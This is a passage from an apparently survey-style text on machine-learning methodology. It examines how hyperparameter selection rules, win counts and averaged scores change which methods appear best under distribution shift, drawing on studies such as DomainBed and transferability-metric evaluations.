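With four domains and 20 configurations, choosing a configuration separately for each test domain requires training 80 models per method with pooled source validation, or 240 plus four retrained models with leave-one-domain-out validation. Choosing once on all the data requires much less computation, but Cawley and Talbot found that it understated the error of kernel ridge regression on all 13 datasets, although they tuned only two hyperparameters. On a breast cancer dataset, it understated the error by 1.19 points, while the three classifiers in their fair comparison differed by only 0.22 points.

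The researcher who chose c2 in the invented example applied the same principle to pairs instead of domains. This is safe only if no other pair has the same target. If pairs 1 and 2 both used sketches as the target, labelled sketches would have influenced the choice for pair 1.

Nested selection may pick a different configuration for each target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this and call an algorithm incomplete if it comes without a way to choose its configuration. Yu and colleagues object that tuning separately for each test domain may not reflect real use, where one model must handle many unknown domains. Their objection is strongest against oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain. If the choice uses only source data, the configurations differ because the sources differ, as they would for users who tune on their own data.

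A method may also do well under oracle selection and badly under every rule that works without target labels. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) suggests that using a small set of labelled target examples may be reasonable in such cases, and asks researchers to report in detail how they chose their hyperparameters.

A researcher who tries ten selection rules on the same targets and reports the best repeats the original mistake with rules instead of configurations, even if each rule uses only source data. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* therefore used separate datasets to design a rule and to test it. Its author designed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, where the target scores of all 64 configurations were available. The rule keeps the 16 best configurations by pooled source validation, then picks the one for which the leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation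 between domains is highest. The author fixed this rule before training anything on the other two datasets, where it had the five wins and nine losses mentioned earlier.

Configurations that pooled validation had ranked second to eighth won five comparisons and lost three. Those ranked ninth to sixteenth lost all six of theirs. Limiting the choice to a shortlist of the top eight might therefore improve results, but this needs a test on new datasets because the idea came from the results on these 14 targets.

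### Reporting every configuration, or relying on one split

Researchers can avoid selection altogether by reporting every configuration. In the invented example, X beats Y once with c1 and three times with c2, so it wins four of eight comparisons. This removes any objection to the choice of configuration, but it means judging methods partly on settings that no one would use. A third of the configurations that Shen and colleagues tried found far fewer active molecules than the rest, and any user would have discarded them after one validation run. As a compromise, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) averages over the ten configurations that do best in source validation. The result then depends less on a single configuration that may have scored well by luck, and averaging only the top ten excludes most of the very poor settings.

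One split can be enough if configurations keep their order across shifts. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, the rank correlation between pooled source validation and target accuracy over all 64 configurations averaged 0.94 on Office-Home and 0.81 on VLCS. In the mine study by Platte and colleagues, the results for a new phone and a new person correlated at 0.89, so either test would have been a useful guide to the other. But a high correlation may only mean that bad configurations are bad everywhere. To choose a configuration, a researcher also needs to know whether the order holds among the best few.

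If the best few configurations score almost equally, picking the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can still change which method wins more often when a rival's scores lie between theirs.

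## What experiments show about choosing configurations for unseen data

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (November 2026) reports the most direct test of a selection rule on new data. It compared two rules on the same 64 configurations, so any difference in accuracy came only from which configuration each rule chose. One rule was pooled source validation, and the other was the two-step rule described earlier, which adds leave-one-domain-out scores to pooled validation. The 14 new targets were four camera locations from TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, and ten car models from SVIRO, a collection of artificial images of rear seats.

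### A higher mean with fewer wins

The new rule raised balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers, averaged over classes) by 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. Accuracy was higher on five targets and lower on nine.

The mean and the win count disagree partly because the wins were larger, averaging 1.31 points compared with 0.81 for the losses. They also disagree because the mean gives each dataset half the weight, so each camera location counts two and a half times as much as each car. The new rule gained 0.444 points on the cameras and lost 0.251 on the cars. The whole gain came from one location, where accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.2%. Without that location, the overall mean would be −0.28 points.

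Other ways of combining the same 140 trained networks give other answers:

| How to combine the results | New rule against pooled validation |
| --- | --- |
| Mean, each dataset counting equally | +0.097 points |
| Mean, each target counting equally | −0.052 points |
| Median target | −0.177 points |
| Share of targets won | 0.36 |
| Share of single runs won | 0.53 |

The last two rows both show fractions of best, but a different rule scores higher in each. The author trained each chosen configuration five times per target. On two of the cars, the new rule was ahead in four of the five runs, but one bad run outweighed the other four. Overall, the new rule won 37 of the 70 runs.

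Chance could easily have reversed most of these wins and losses. The median standard deviation in accuracy between runs of the same configuration was 2.25 points on the wildlife photographs and 1.17 on the car interiors. If the runs were independent, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points on the photographs and 0.7 on the interiors. Ten of the 14 differences were smaller than the standard error for their dataset.

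As designed, the new rule found a configuration with a better leave-one-domain-out score than pooled validation's choice for each of the 14 targets. But only five of those configurations were more accurate on the target than pooled validation's choice.

Changing the rule afterwards didn't help. The author compared nine rules of this type, including the frozen one, on all 22 targets from the four benchmarks, and each lost to pooled validation more often than it won. The shortlist of eight, which the first results seemed to favour, had eight wins, four ties and ten losses, with a mean of −0.37 points. When the author chose a rule on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, the average was −0.43 points.

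An earlier experiment in the same study gave a similar result. It used a score that combined the average and worst results on left-out source domains. With the stronger of two search methods, accuracy changed by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to 0.83) and by −0.34 points on product reviews (−0.65 to −0.05).

Pooled validation was hard to beat partly because its choices were already close to the best. On the eight development targets, where the author measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations, its choice was on average 0.94 points below the best one. Choosing by the leave-one-domain-out average left a gap of 2.06 points. The median configuration was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best, so pooled validation avoided most of the possible loss. The best of 64 noisy scores is also partly due to luck, so the true gap for pooled validation was probably smaller than 0.94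 points.

### When the validation split hides the shift

Pooled validation worked on those benchmarks because configurations that did well on the source mostly did well on the target too. That pattern did not hold in the September 2026 mine study by Platte and colleagues, where the ranking of 112 configurations on the random split correlated at only about 0.3 with the rankings on a new phone and for a new person. Those two rankings correlated with each other at 0.89.

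The 16 configurations that failed on every test used only the total strength of the magnetic field. When Platte and colleagues removed them, the correlations with the random split fell to −0.05 and −0.11, effectively no relationship. Scores on the random split could therefore separate working configurations from failed ones but could not rank the working ones. Without the failures, the two shifted tests still had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Part of that agreement comes from the test design, because the new person also carried a phone that had supplied no training data.

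The input type that performs best can depend on the split. Platte and colleagues fed their networks eight versions of the magnetic readings, four of which included the phone's orientation. In both mines, those four had the best median ranks on the random split, but the plain three-axis reading without orientation came first on a new phone. In the second mine, they also compared the three-axis reading with and without orientation in 144 matched pairs of configurations. Adding orientation helped slightly on the random split, but with a new person it improved none of the pairs, so its fraction of best was 0.

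The evidence about the overall order of the input types is weaker because there were only eight. The rank correlations between the random split and the shifted tests ranged from −0.29 to 0.36, and Platte and colleagues note that with so few items they cannot rule out moderate agreement. The drop after adding orientation is much better established because it appeared in both mines across many matched pairs.

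Choosing a configuration on a realistic split doesn't remove luck either. The best precision for a new person in the first mine, 0.69, came from a configuration whose repeated training runs fell into two separate groups. Anyone who picked it for that score and trained it again might have got a much worse network.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* estimated on a larger scale how much source validation misses, using more than 410,000 experiments. The researchers trained networks to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from phone sensors, then used source validation to pick a checkpoint, a state of the network saved during training. For the most elaborate combinations of methods, this captured 53% of the gain available to oracle selection when the target was a new dataset, and 26% when the target was a new phone position on the body.

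The same study shows that the way configurations are handled can change which method scores higher on average. ERM++ is a refined version of ordinary training that, among other changes, averages the network's parameters. Over all runs on new datasets, it averaged 0.8 points less than ordinary training. When the configuration was chosen by source validation, it averaged 0.8 points more, but this lead was not statistically significant. Another method, VREx, penalises differences in error between domains. On new phone positions, it beat ordinary training in 52.1% of runs, but its mean score was one point lower.

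### Earlier evidence: equal selection in DomainBed

Older studies explain why researchers now pay so much attention to selection. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that in many papers on new training algorithms, configurations were either chosen by untested rules of thumb or chosen by a method that wasn't reported, so a reported gain could have come from tuning rather than the algorithm. In their DomainBed benchmark, they tested nine algorithms with the same networks, image augmentation and number of configurations, and applied three selection rules to each. This required training 45,900 networks.

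No algorithm's average over the seven datasets beat that of ordinary training by more than one point under any rule. The table shows five of the nine algorithms. CORAL and MMD are designed to make the network's internal features statistically similar in every domain, and IRM is designed to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. The fractions of best are calculated across all nine algorithms, with each dataset counted as one setting and ties split.

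| Algorithm | Mean, pooled | Mean, leave-one-domain-out | Mean, oracle | Fraction of best, pooled | Fraction of best, leave-one-domain-out | Fraction of best, oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.29 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0 |
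| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Ordinary training looks like one of the worst choices if only wins are counted, but its mean is always within a point of the highest. Under oracle selection, MMD has the highest mean of the nine algorithms but no wins, while Group DRO has the second-lowest mean but ties for the most wins. One of Group DRO's two wins, on PACS, was by 87.2% to 87.1%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. CORAL is the only algorithm that does well on both measures under all three selection rules, but its mean is never more than 0.2 points above that of ordinary training.

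Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ordinary training beat the best previously published averages on four benchmarks, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. This comparison is weaker evidence about selection because they used a larger network than most earlier work and stronger augmentation. They point out that rival methods might improve with the same changes.

### Carrying a choice to another dataset

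Tuning on one dataset and reusing the configuration on others saves a lot of computation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) measured how well this works in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied six methods that learn, without labels, to describe images by separate properties such as an object's shape and colour, and trained over 14,000 models across six regularisation strengths, 50 seeds and eight datasets.

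In each of 10,000 trials, they took the models from one seed and picked the configuration, including the method, that scored best on one dataset by one measure of quality. They then compared this choice with a randomly picked model under another seed. The choice did at least as well in these shares of trials:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same quality measure | 81.9% | 59.6% |
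| Different quality measure | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so a choice that gave no benefit would score slightly above 50%. Changing only the dataset therefore removed most of the benefit of tuning, and changing the measure as well removed almost all of it. Like a fraction-of-best score, these percentages do not measure the size of each win.

Scores carried over consistently only from a dataset of simple white shapes to a copy with randomly coloured shapes. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method together with the regularisation strength explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, so even a well-chosen configuration could produce a poor model, which could not be reliably recognised without labels.

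Each of these models was trained on the dataset it was scored on, so the experiment tests whether a configuration transfers but doesn't test a trained model on shifted data. It is therefore most relevant to studies that tune once and then retrain for every source.

### 715,000 versions of one comparison

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, tested rules for a related task, choosing which pretrained network to train further on a target dataset. A transferability metric scores each candidate from its response to labelled target images, which takes much less computation than training them all. The best metric differed between earlier papers, none of which had used more than about 500 experiments.

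In this study, an experiment consisted of a pool of candidate networks, a target dataset and a way of measuring success. Agostinelli and colleagues varied all three to produce 297,000 experiments on labelling the parts of an image, where the candidates differed in their training data, and 418,000 on image classification, where they differed in architecture. They then calculated each metric's "win rate", a fraction-of-best score equal to the share of experiments in which that metric was the best of five.

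| Metric | Labelling image parts | Classification | Classification, by accuracy of the chosen network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogME | 56% | 17% | 53% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% | 30% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% | 2% |

N-LEEP was last in one scenario and first in the other. The two right-hand columns come from the same classification experiments. The middle column averages four measures of success, three of which assess whether the metric ranked the candidates correctly. The last column uses only the fourth, a ratio to best that divides the accuracy of the metric's top candidate by the best accuracy in the pool. That measure matters most to someone who needs a single network, and LogME scores highest on it.

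Agostinelli and colleagues ranked the five metrics in every experiment and calculated how well the rankings agreed when one part of the experiment changed (1 for identical orders, 0 for no agreement). Changing the target dataset affected the rankings most. When only the target changed, agreement averaged 0.23 for labelling image parts and 0.62 for classification. When only the pool of networks changed, it averaged 0.60 and 0.80. However, those last two figures are raised by the heavy overlap between pools, since any two pools of 11 networks drawn from the same 16 share at least six.

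The overlap also means that the 715,000 experiments contain much less information than 715,000 independent ones would. The first 297,000 reuse the results of 272 training runs, in which 17 networks were each trained further on 16 other datasets. These experiments cover only 17 target datasets, with over 17,000 experiments for each. LogME's 56% therefore describes those 17 datasets fairly precisely but only roughly predicts how it would do on a new one.

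A third test instead kept one network fixed and used the metrics to predict which of 100 target tasks would suit it best. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, LogME's average rank correlation with the true order was −0.78. Simply counting the classes scored 0.87, so this setup mostly rewarded metrics for tracking the number of classes. When all the tasks had the same number of classes, LogME's average was 0.46. GBC had the highest average, 0.54, but LogME scored highest on two of the four datasets.

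### The dispute over the best of 179 classifiers

In the oldest case, the tuning data overlapped with the test data, though there was no deliberate distribution shift. In 2014, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues concluded that random forests were "clearly the best family of classifiers". On most datasets, they trained on half the examples and chose each classifier's configuration by its accuracy on the other half. They then evaluated that configuration with four-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset. They argued that this could not bias the results because tuning and testing used different data.

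Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) replied in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* that the tuning and test data were different but overlapped. On 102 of the 121 datasets, half the test examples had already been used to choose the configuration, so the test accuracy of tuned classifiers was probably too high. The four test parts also overlapped. In the smallest dataset, which had ten examples, two appeared in three test parts each and six appeared in none.

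The reply did not repeat the tuning with separate test data, so it does not show how large the inflation was. One of the leading random forests had no tuned hyperparameters, so it could not benefit from the leak. It still averaged 81.58% on the datasets that all eight leading classifiers completed, only 0.26 points below the highest average. The leak therefore can't explain why random forests did well in general. The leak could still have changed the order among the leaders, since Fregonara and colleagues later measured gains of 0.1 to 2.8 points from tuning on test data.

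The ranking depended on how failed runs were handled. The original study left a dataset out of a classifier's mean if the classifier crashed on it, so the means covered different datasets. By those means, a random forest led with 82.30%, ahead of a neural network called the kernel extreme learning machine with 81.96%. When Wainberg and colleagues compared the eight leading classifiers on only the datasets that all eight had completed, the neural network led by 81.84% to 81.78%, and all eight were within about one point of each other. The neural network had crashed on seven datasets, more than any of the others, and the corrected comparison ignores those crashes.

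The original study found no significant difference between its top random forest and the other classifiers in that group. The top random forest was best on 9.9% of the datasets (a measure called PAMA), behind the kernel extreme learning machine at 13.2% and a support vector machine at 10.7%.

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues also argued that the random forest beat the support vector machine by larger margins than it lost by, with totals of 193.8 points in its favour and 139.8 against. Wainberg and colleagues found that these totals were for a different version of random forest. The correct totals were 220.4 and 219.6, an average advantage of 0.007 points per dataset. The evidence supports a group of strong classifiers with no clear winner.

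### How much harm one split does

On most of the image datasets, source validation did almost as well as oracle selection. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 2.0 points higher with oracle selection than with pooled validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose configurations on 20% of the target data and tested on the other 80%, so the gain did not come from reusing test examples. Most of it came from Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and TerraIncognita (5.5 points). The average gain on the other five datasets was 0.4 points.

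The harm is much greater when the configuration determines how much a model relies on a signal that fails on the target. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. On this dataset, IRM's accuracy was 51.8% with pooled validation and 70.2% with oracle selection, a difference of 18.4 points. Under pooled validation, all nine algorithms scored within half a point of one another, which hid IRM's advantage. Colour helps on the source data, so source validation probably favoured configurations that used it. In the mines, the phone's orientation also seems to have helped on the source data and failed on the target.

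Validating on left-out source domains doesn't reliably improve the choice of configuration. In DomainBed, it lowered the average score of ordinary training by 3.2 points compared with pooled validation, and Colored MNIST accounted for 2.5 of those points. The two shifted tests in the mine agreed closely, which suggests that a researcher who expects a particular change after deployment will usually learn more from a small validation set that contains that change than from a large one that doesn't.

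The leading methods in both DomainBed and the 179-classifier study were less than a point apart, so even a small error in choosing configurations can change a count of wins.

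## Which image models and representations hold up under shift

In DomainBed, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same pretrained network. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, varied the network instead. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image networks, chose the learning rate and regularisation strength by pooled source validation, and tested each network on one held-out domain per benchmark. The table sets their strongest networks beside DomainBed's results for a standard network, ResNet-50, on the same domains (accuracy in percent):

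| Benchmark | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Larger network, ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| Office-Home | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |

The best algorithm beats ordinary training on all four benchmarks, and the larger network beats the best algorithm on all four. Counting wins makes these improvements look equal, although the first is one or two points and the second is between 5 and 23. The best algorithm was also almost certain to beat ordinary training every time, because it is whichever algorithm scored highest on that benchmark.

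The larger networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and they were pretrained on 14 million labelled images. Their lead could come from size, design or data. Naganuma and colleagues partly separated these causes. Within almost every design, larger versions did better on the held-out domains, and the same design did better after pretraining on more images. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern for detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors were trained on the output of one generator, and those that used larger pretrained networks were better at recognising the output of generators they had never seen.

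The exceptions look like another case of choosing on one split. An automatic search designed the EfficientNet networks to maximise validation accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They did worse on the held-out domains than other networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. Three newer training recipes raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, but the resulting versions often did worse than the original after fine-tuning.

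### Nineteen methods and no consistent winner

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. The methods included network designs, training algorithms, augmentation and pretraining. In each dataset, they made one attribute the label, such as an object's shape, and used a second, such as its colour, to create three kinds of shift. In a spurious correlation, colour predicts shape in the training data but not in the test data. In low-data drift, some colours are rare in the training data, and in unseen data shift, some colours are missing from it entirely.

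Wiles and colleagues ran every configuration with five seeds and, for each seed, kept the configuration with the highest validation accuracy. The validation data came from the training distribution, except for unseen data shift on the two real-world datasets, Camelyon17 (tissue slides) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs), where they used a separate shifted set. When they used validation data from the training distribution for those two as well, the methods' relative performance stayed much the same.

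The study defined "best" in two ways. For the first two shifts, it meant the largest average percentage gain over a baseline ResNet, and for unseen data shift, the best median rank among the 19 methods. Neither is a count of wins, which large studies of shift rarely report. *HyperTime* (2023), on tuning models for data that change over time, comes close with its "winning fold number", the number of test periods on which a method did best.

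The best method depended on the type of shift. CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with a different value of the second attribute, did best under spurious correlation, and pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and standard augmentation ranked best.

The individual results appear only in charts, but the written description allows a rough count for unseen data shift. Pretraining did best on all four synthetic datasets but on neither of the two real-world ones, so its fraction of best is about 0.67. On Camelyon17, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, an algorithm designed to make features from different domains indistinguishable. On iWildCam, they were two network designs, a vision transformer and a plain multilayer network.

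The choice of label can also make the methods perform almost equally well. On dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, the methods differed in performance when predicting the shape of objects in unseen colours. When Wiles and colleagues swapped the attributes, so that the methods predicted the colour of unseen shapes, all of them were almost perfect.

Wiles and colleagues concluded, contrary to DomainBed, that methods had improved on ordinary training. Most of the gains came from pretraining and augmentation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had given to every algorithm they tested, so the two findings disagree less than they seem to. The specialised training algorithms were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

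In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended this design to several shifts at once, such as an unseen image style combined with a spurious correlation. They tested 26 methods on 168 source-target pairs, training over 100,000 models and tuning them on source validation data. Simple augmentation performed best overall. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which the best method varied, because a method can do well under nearly every shift without ranking first under any of them.

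A method could have a fraction-of-best score of 0.98 over those 168 pairs without being best on any of the three naturally occurring shifts, which are new hospitals, new camera locations, and satellite images from new times and regions. Five of the eight datasets have labelled attributes, and Jeon and colleagues built 33 shifts from each, which gives the other 165 pairs.

### How far source accuracy predicts target accuracy

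If the best method changes from one shift to the next, a user needs some way to predict it. Wenzel and colleagues tested the available predictors on their 172 pairs. Accuracy on new examples from the source had an average rank correlation of about 0.49 with target accuracy. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images did almost as well, but added next to nothing once source accuracy was known. Only accuracy on a different shifted dataset was a clearly better predictor than source accuracy, and not every user has such a dataset.

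The average of 0.49 covers four patterns. On DomainNet and Office-Home (photographs and drawings of everyday objects), target accuracy rose steadily with source accuracy. On some source-target pairs, every network did badly on the target regardless of its source accuracy. On others, including several from the wildlife collection TerraIncognita, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. On still others, nearly all the networks were close to perfect on the source but differed widely on the target, so source validation could not be used to choose between them. Wenzel and colleagues showed that the steady rise holds only for some datasets, although earlier studies had reported it as a general law.

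They also compared nine architectures, choosing the augmentation for each by source validation. Three transformers, DeiT (36.4%), Swin (37.1%) and ViT-B (38.4%), had the lowest average error on the targets. DenseNet had the highest, at 44.3%. The order on source data was almost the same. But each architecture came with its own pretraining procedure, so these differences do not isolate the effect of design.

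Counting wins might well rank the architectures differently. The paper reports only averages for them, but SVIRO, the collection of artificial car interiors, would dominate a count because its ten domains form 90 of the 172 pairs. Almost all of those 90 follow the last pattern, in which source accuracy is near its ceiling. Wenzel and colleagues observed that in this pattern the order of the networks on the target looked largely random from pair to pair. More than half of an unweighted count would therefore come from one kind of image, with wins distributed almost by chance.

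One of their results is already a fraction-of-best score for two methods. With only ten training images per class, adjusting just the final layer of a pretrained network worked better than adjusting the whole network on four of the ten tasks (40%, Wilson interval 0.17 to 0.69). With full training sets, adjusting the whole network was better on most tasks.

A newer comparison of architectures, *CLIMP* (2026), shows that average accuracy and number of wins can rank models differently. It tests image-text models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, on five variants of ImageNet. The Mamba-1 version has the highest average accuracy, 35.2%, two points above the best transformer, RoPE-ViT. But RoPE-ViT is best on at least two variants and Mamba-2 on another, so Mamba-1 can have won at most two and can at best tie with RoPE-ViT. Most of Mamba-1's lead in average accuracy comes from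 ImageNet-O, where it beats every transformer by at least eight points, which contributes at least 1.6 of the two points.

### Subsets on which the better model does worse

Across all 172 pairs, Wenzel and colleagues never saw target accuracy fall systematically as source accuracy rose. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that target accuracy does fall this way on large parts of some test sets, and that averaging over the whole set hides it.

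For each benchmark they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the source data and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. An optimiser then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlation on models that had played no part in the search, so the subset could not simply fit the quirks of particular models. The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

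| Target data | Examples in full | Examples in subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of X-rays, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On the 55,000 selected ones it was −0.60.

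The search was designed to find this reversal, so its result needs to be compared with other subsets. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled examples alone do not explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the test used models from different architecture families.

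It is harder to tell what the selected examples have in common. The X-ray subset had a higher share of patients with a certain group of pleural conditions (68% against 61%), but most of the datasets have no such records. The sizes in the table also don't predict how often a user would meet these cases, because the optimiser assembled the subsets and they don't correspond to a real hospital or camera.

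The finding matters for any count of wins that treats a test set as one setting. Suppose model M gets 90% of 750 ordinary images right and 30% of 250 unusual ones, while model N gets 80% and 50%. M wins the setting by 75% to 72.5%, but if the two groups were separate settings, each model would win one. Worst-case scores over whole test sets would also hide M's weakness on unusual images, because its 75% averages both groups. A researcher has to record results for smaller groups, such as patients with one diagnosis, before computing any summary.

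### The data that train the final classifier

An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a linear head, which turns that representation into a label. The accuracy that researchers measure under shift depends on both parts, so it doesn't show by itself how well the representation holds up.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separated the two. They trained backbones on source data in three ways: supervised training, which uses the labels; self-supervised training, which teaches the network without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image; and autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. For each backbone, they then trained one head on source data and another on a small labelled sample of target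 data, and tested both on the target.

In the clearest example, each image joins two pictures, a handwritten digit and a vehicle. In the source data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane. The model has to name the vehicle in the target data, where the pairing is random and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Backbone | Head trained on source | Head trained on target |
| --- | --- | --- |
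| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| Plain autoencoder | 50.9% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |

All three perform equally poorly with source-trained heads, but the second column shows that they failed for different reasons. SimSiam's representation encoded the vehicle, but its source-trained head had relied on the digit, which predicted the label equally well in the source data. The supervised representation held almost no usable information about the vehicle, so a new head could not help.

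Shi and colleagues reported the target-trained heads as their main result and concluded that representations learned without labels generalise better than supervised ones under a wide variety of shifts. Their tables compare eight methods in eight shifted settings. BYOL, a self-supervised method, has the highest accuracy in three settings, a fraction of best of 0.38. SimCLR and SimSiam (both self-supervised), two of the four autoencoders and supervised training each have the highest accuracy in one. Self-supervised methods therefore lead in five settings, autoencoders in two and supervised training in one.

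This agrees with the paper's conclusion, but the comparison included only one supervised training method and seven alternatives. If all eight were equally good, we would expect supervised training to be best in one setting in eight, and it was.

The verdict also depends on the head. Subtracting the difference the paper reports between the two heads gives the accuracy with source-trained ones. In two settings, the vehicles and a similar test with coloured shapes, every method then falls to about chance, so their winners mean nothing. The other six settings come from Camelyon17 and from FMoW, which consists of satellite images. They are the two original datasets and four versions in which Shi and colleagues removed training images until the hospital or region partly or fully predicted the label. The numbers of wins in those six are:

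| Head and comparison | Self-supervised | Autoencoder | Supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target-trained, best method in each family | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Target-trained, family average | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Source-trained, best method in each family | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Source-trained, family average | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Supervised training's fraction of best goes from 0.17 to 0.67 with the same backbones and test images. Several of these wins are also very narrow. On one version of FMoW, BYOL beat supervised training 32.6% to 32.3%, with a standard deviation of three points for each. On one version of Camelyon17, with source-trained heads, supervised training beat SimCLR by 0.2 points.

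The upper half of the table applies to someone who has a few labelled target images and could train a new head on them. Without such labels, the lower half is the better guide, and the paper's conclusion does not carry over to it. Even the lower-half scores relied on shifted images, because Shi and colleagues tuned these models on a separate set of them.

They also scored each method by its shift sensitivity, which is its source accuracy with a source-trained head minus its target accuracy with a target-trained head. Autoencoders have the smallest drop in five of the eight settings, and supervised training has it in none. On FMoW, an autoencoder called β-VAE has the smallest drop, from 25.1% to 21.7%. Supervised training drops from 73.3% to 35.6% but is still far more accurate on the target. A small drop is therefore a poor reason to choose a model, though it is a reason to trust source accuracy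 as a prediction of target accuracy.

The August 2026 study *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* found the same dependence on the classifier in pretrained networks for blood-cell images. It compared 15 networks without further training, using two kinds of probe on their representations, across all 12 ordered pairs of four datasets. With the linear probe, the best network on the source was also the best on the target in only four of the 12 pairs (0.33, compared with 0.07 for a random pick). The rank correlation between source and target ranged from 0.20 to 0.68. The rankings changed with the probe, so the study describes its results as a test of network and probe together.

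### Generative classifiers: five wins out of five

The comparisons so far mostly involve discriminative classifiers, which learn the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier instead learns the probability of the image given each label, and picks the label that makes the image most likely. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they made several copies of it with different noise, had the model try to remove the noise from each copy under every possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they used a small language model that is given the label first and then predicts the words.

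They compared this approach with ordinary training and three methods meant to resist misleading clues. Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT) use a first network's mistakes to choose which examples to weight more heavily. The third method rebalances the classes. The table gives accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon17. For the other datasets, it gives accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The means and fractions of best are calculated from these figures, with ties split.

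| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments | Mean | Fraction of best | Without generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 50.5 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 53.3 | 48.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| LfF | 28.9 | 34.0 | 66.3 | 31.0 | 49.4 | 41.9 | 0 | 0 |
| JTT | 32.9 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 31.8 | 55.6 | 45.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Class rebalancing | 31.6 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 26.1 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
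| Generative | 79.4 | 69.4 | 90.8 | 35.8 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 1.0 | – |

The win count, the mean and the paper's own summary agree here. The perfect score of five wins out of five includes leads from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds (birds against misleading backgrounds). Its Wilson interval is 0.57 to 1. Among the other four methods, JTT wins more often than ordinary training but has a lower mean.

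The generative classifier won three of the five comparisons on source data. Its source accuracy on CivilComments was 79.8%, against 90.6% for ordinary training, so a team choosing between the two by source accuracy would have rejected the method that did better on the worst-served group. Li and colleagues tuned each method by source accuracy, but this did not favour their own, because they trained the diffusion models with default settings and varied the size and training configuration of the discriminative networks.

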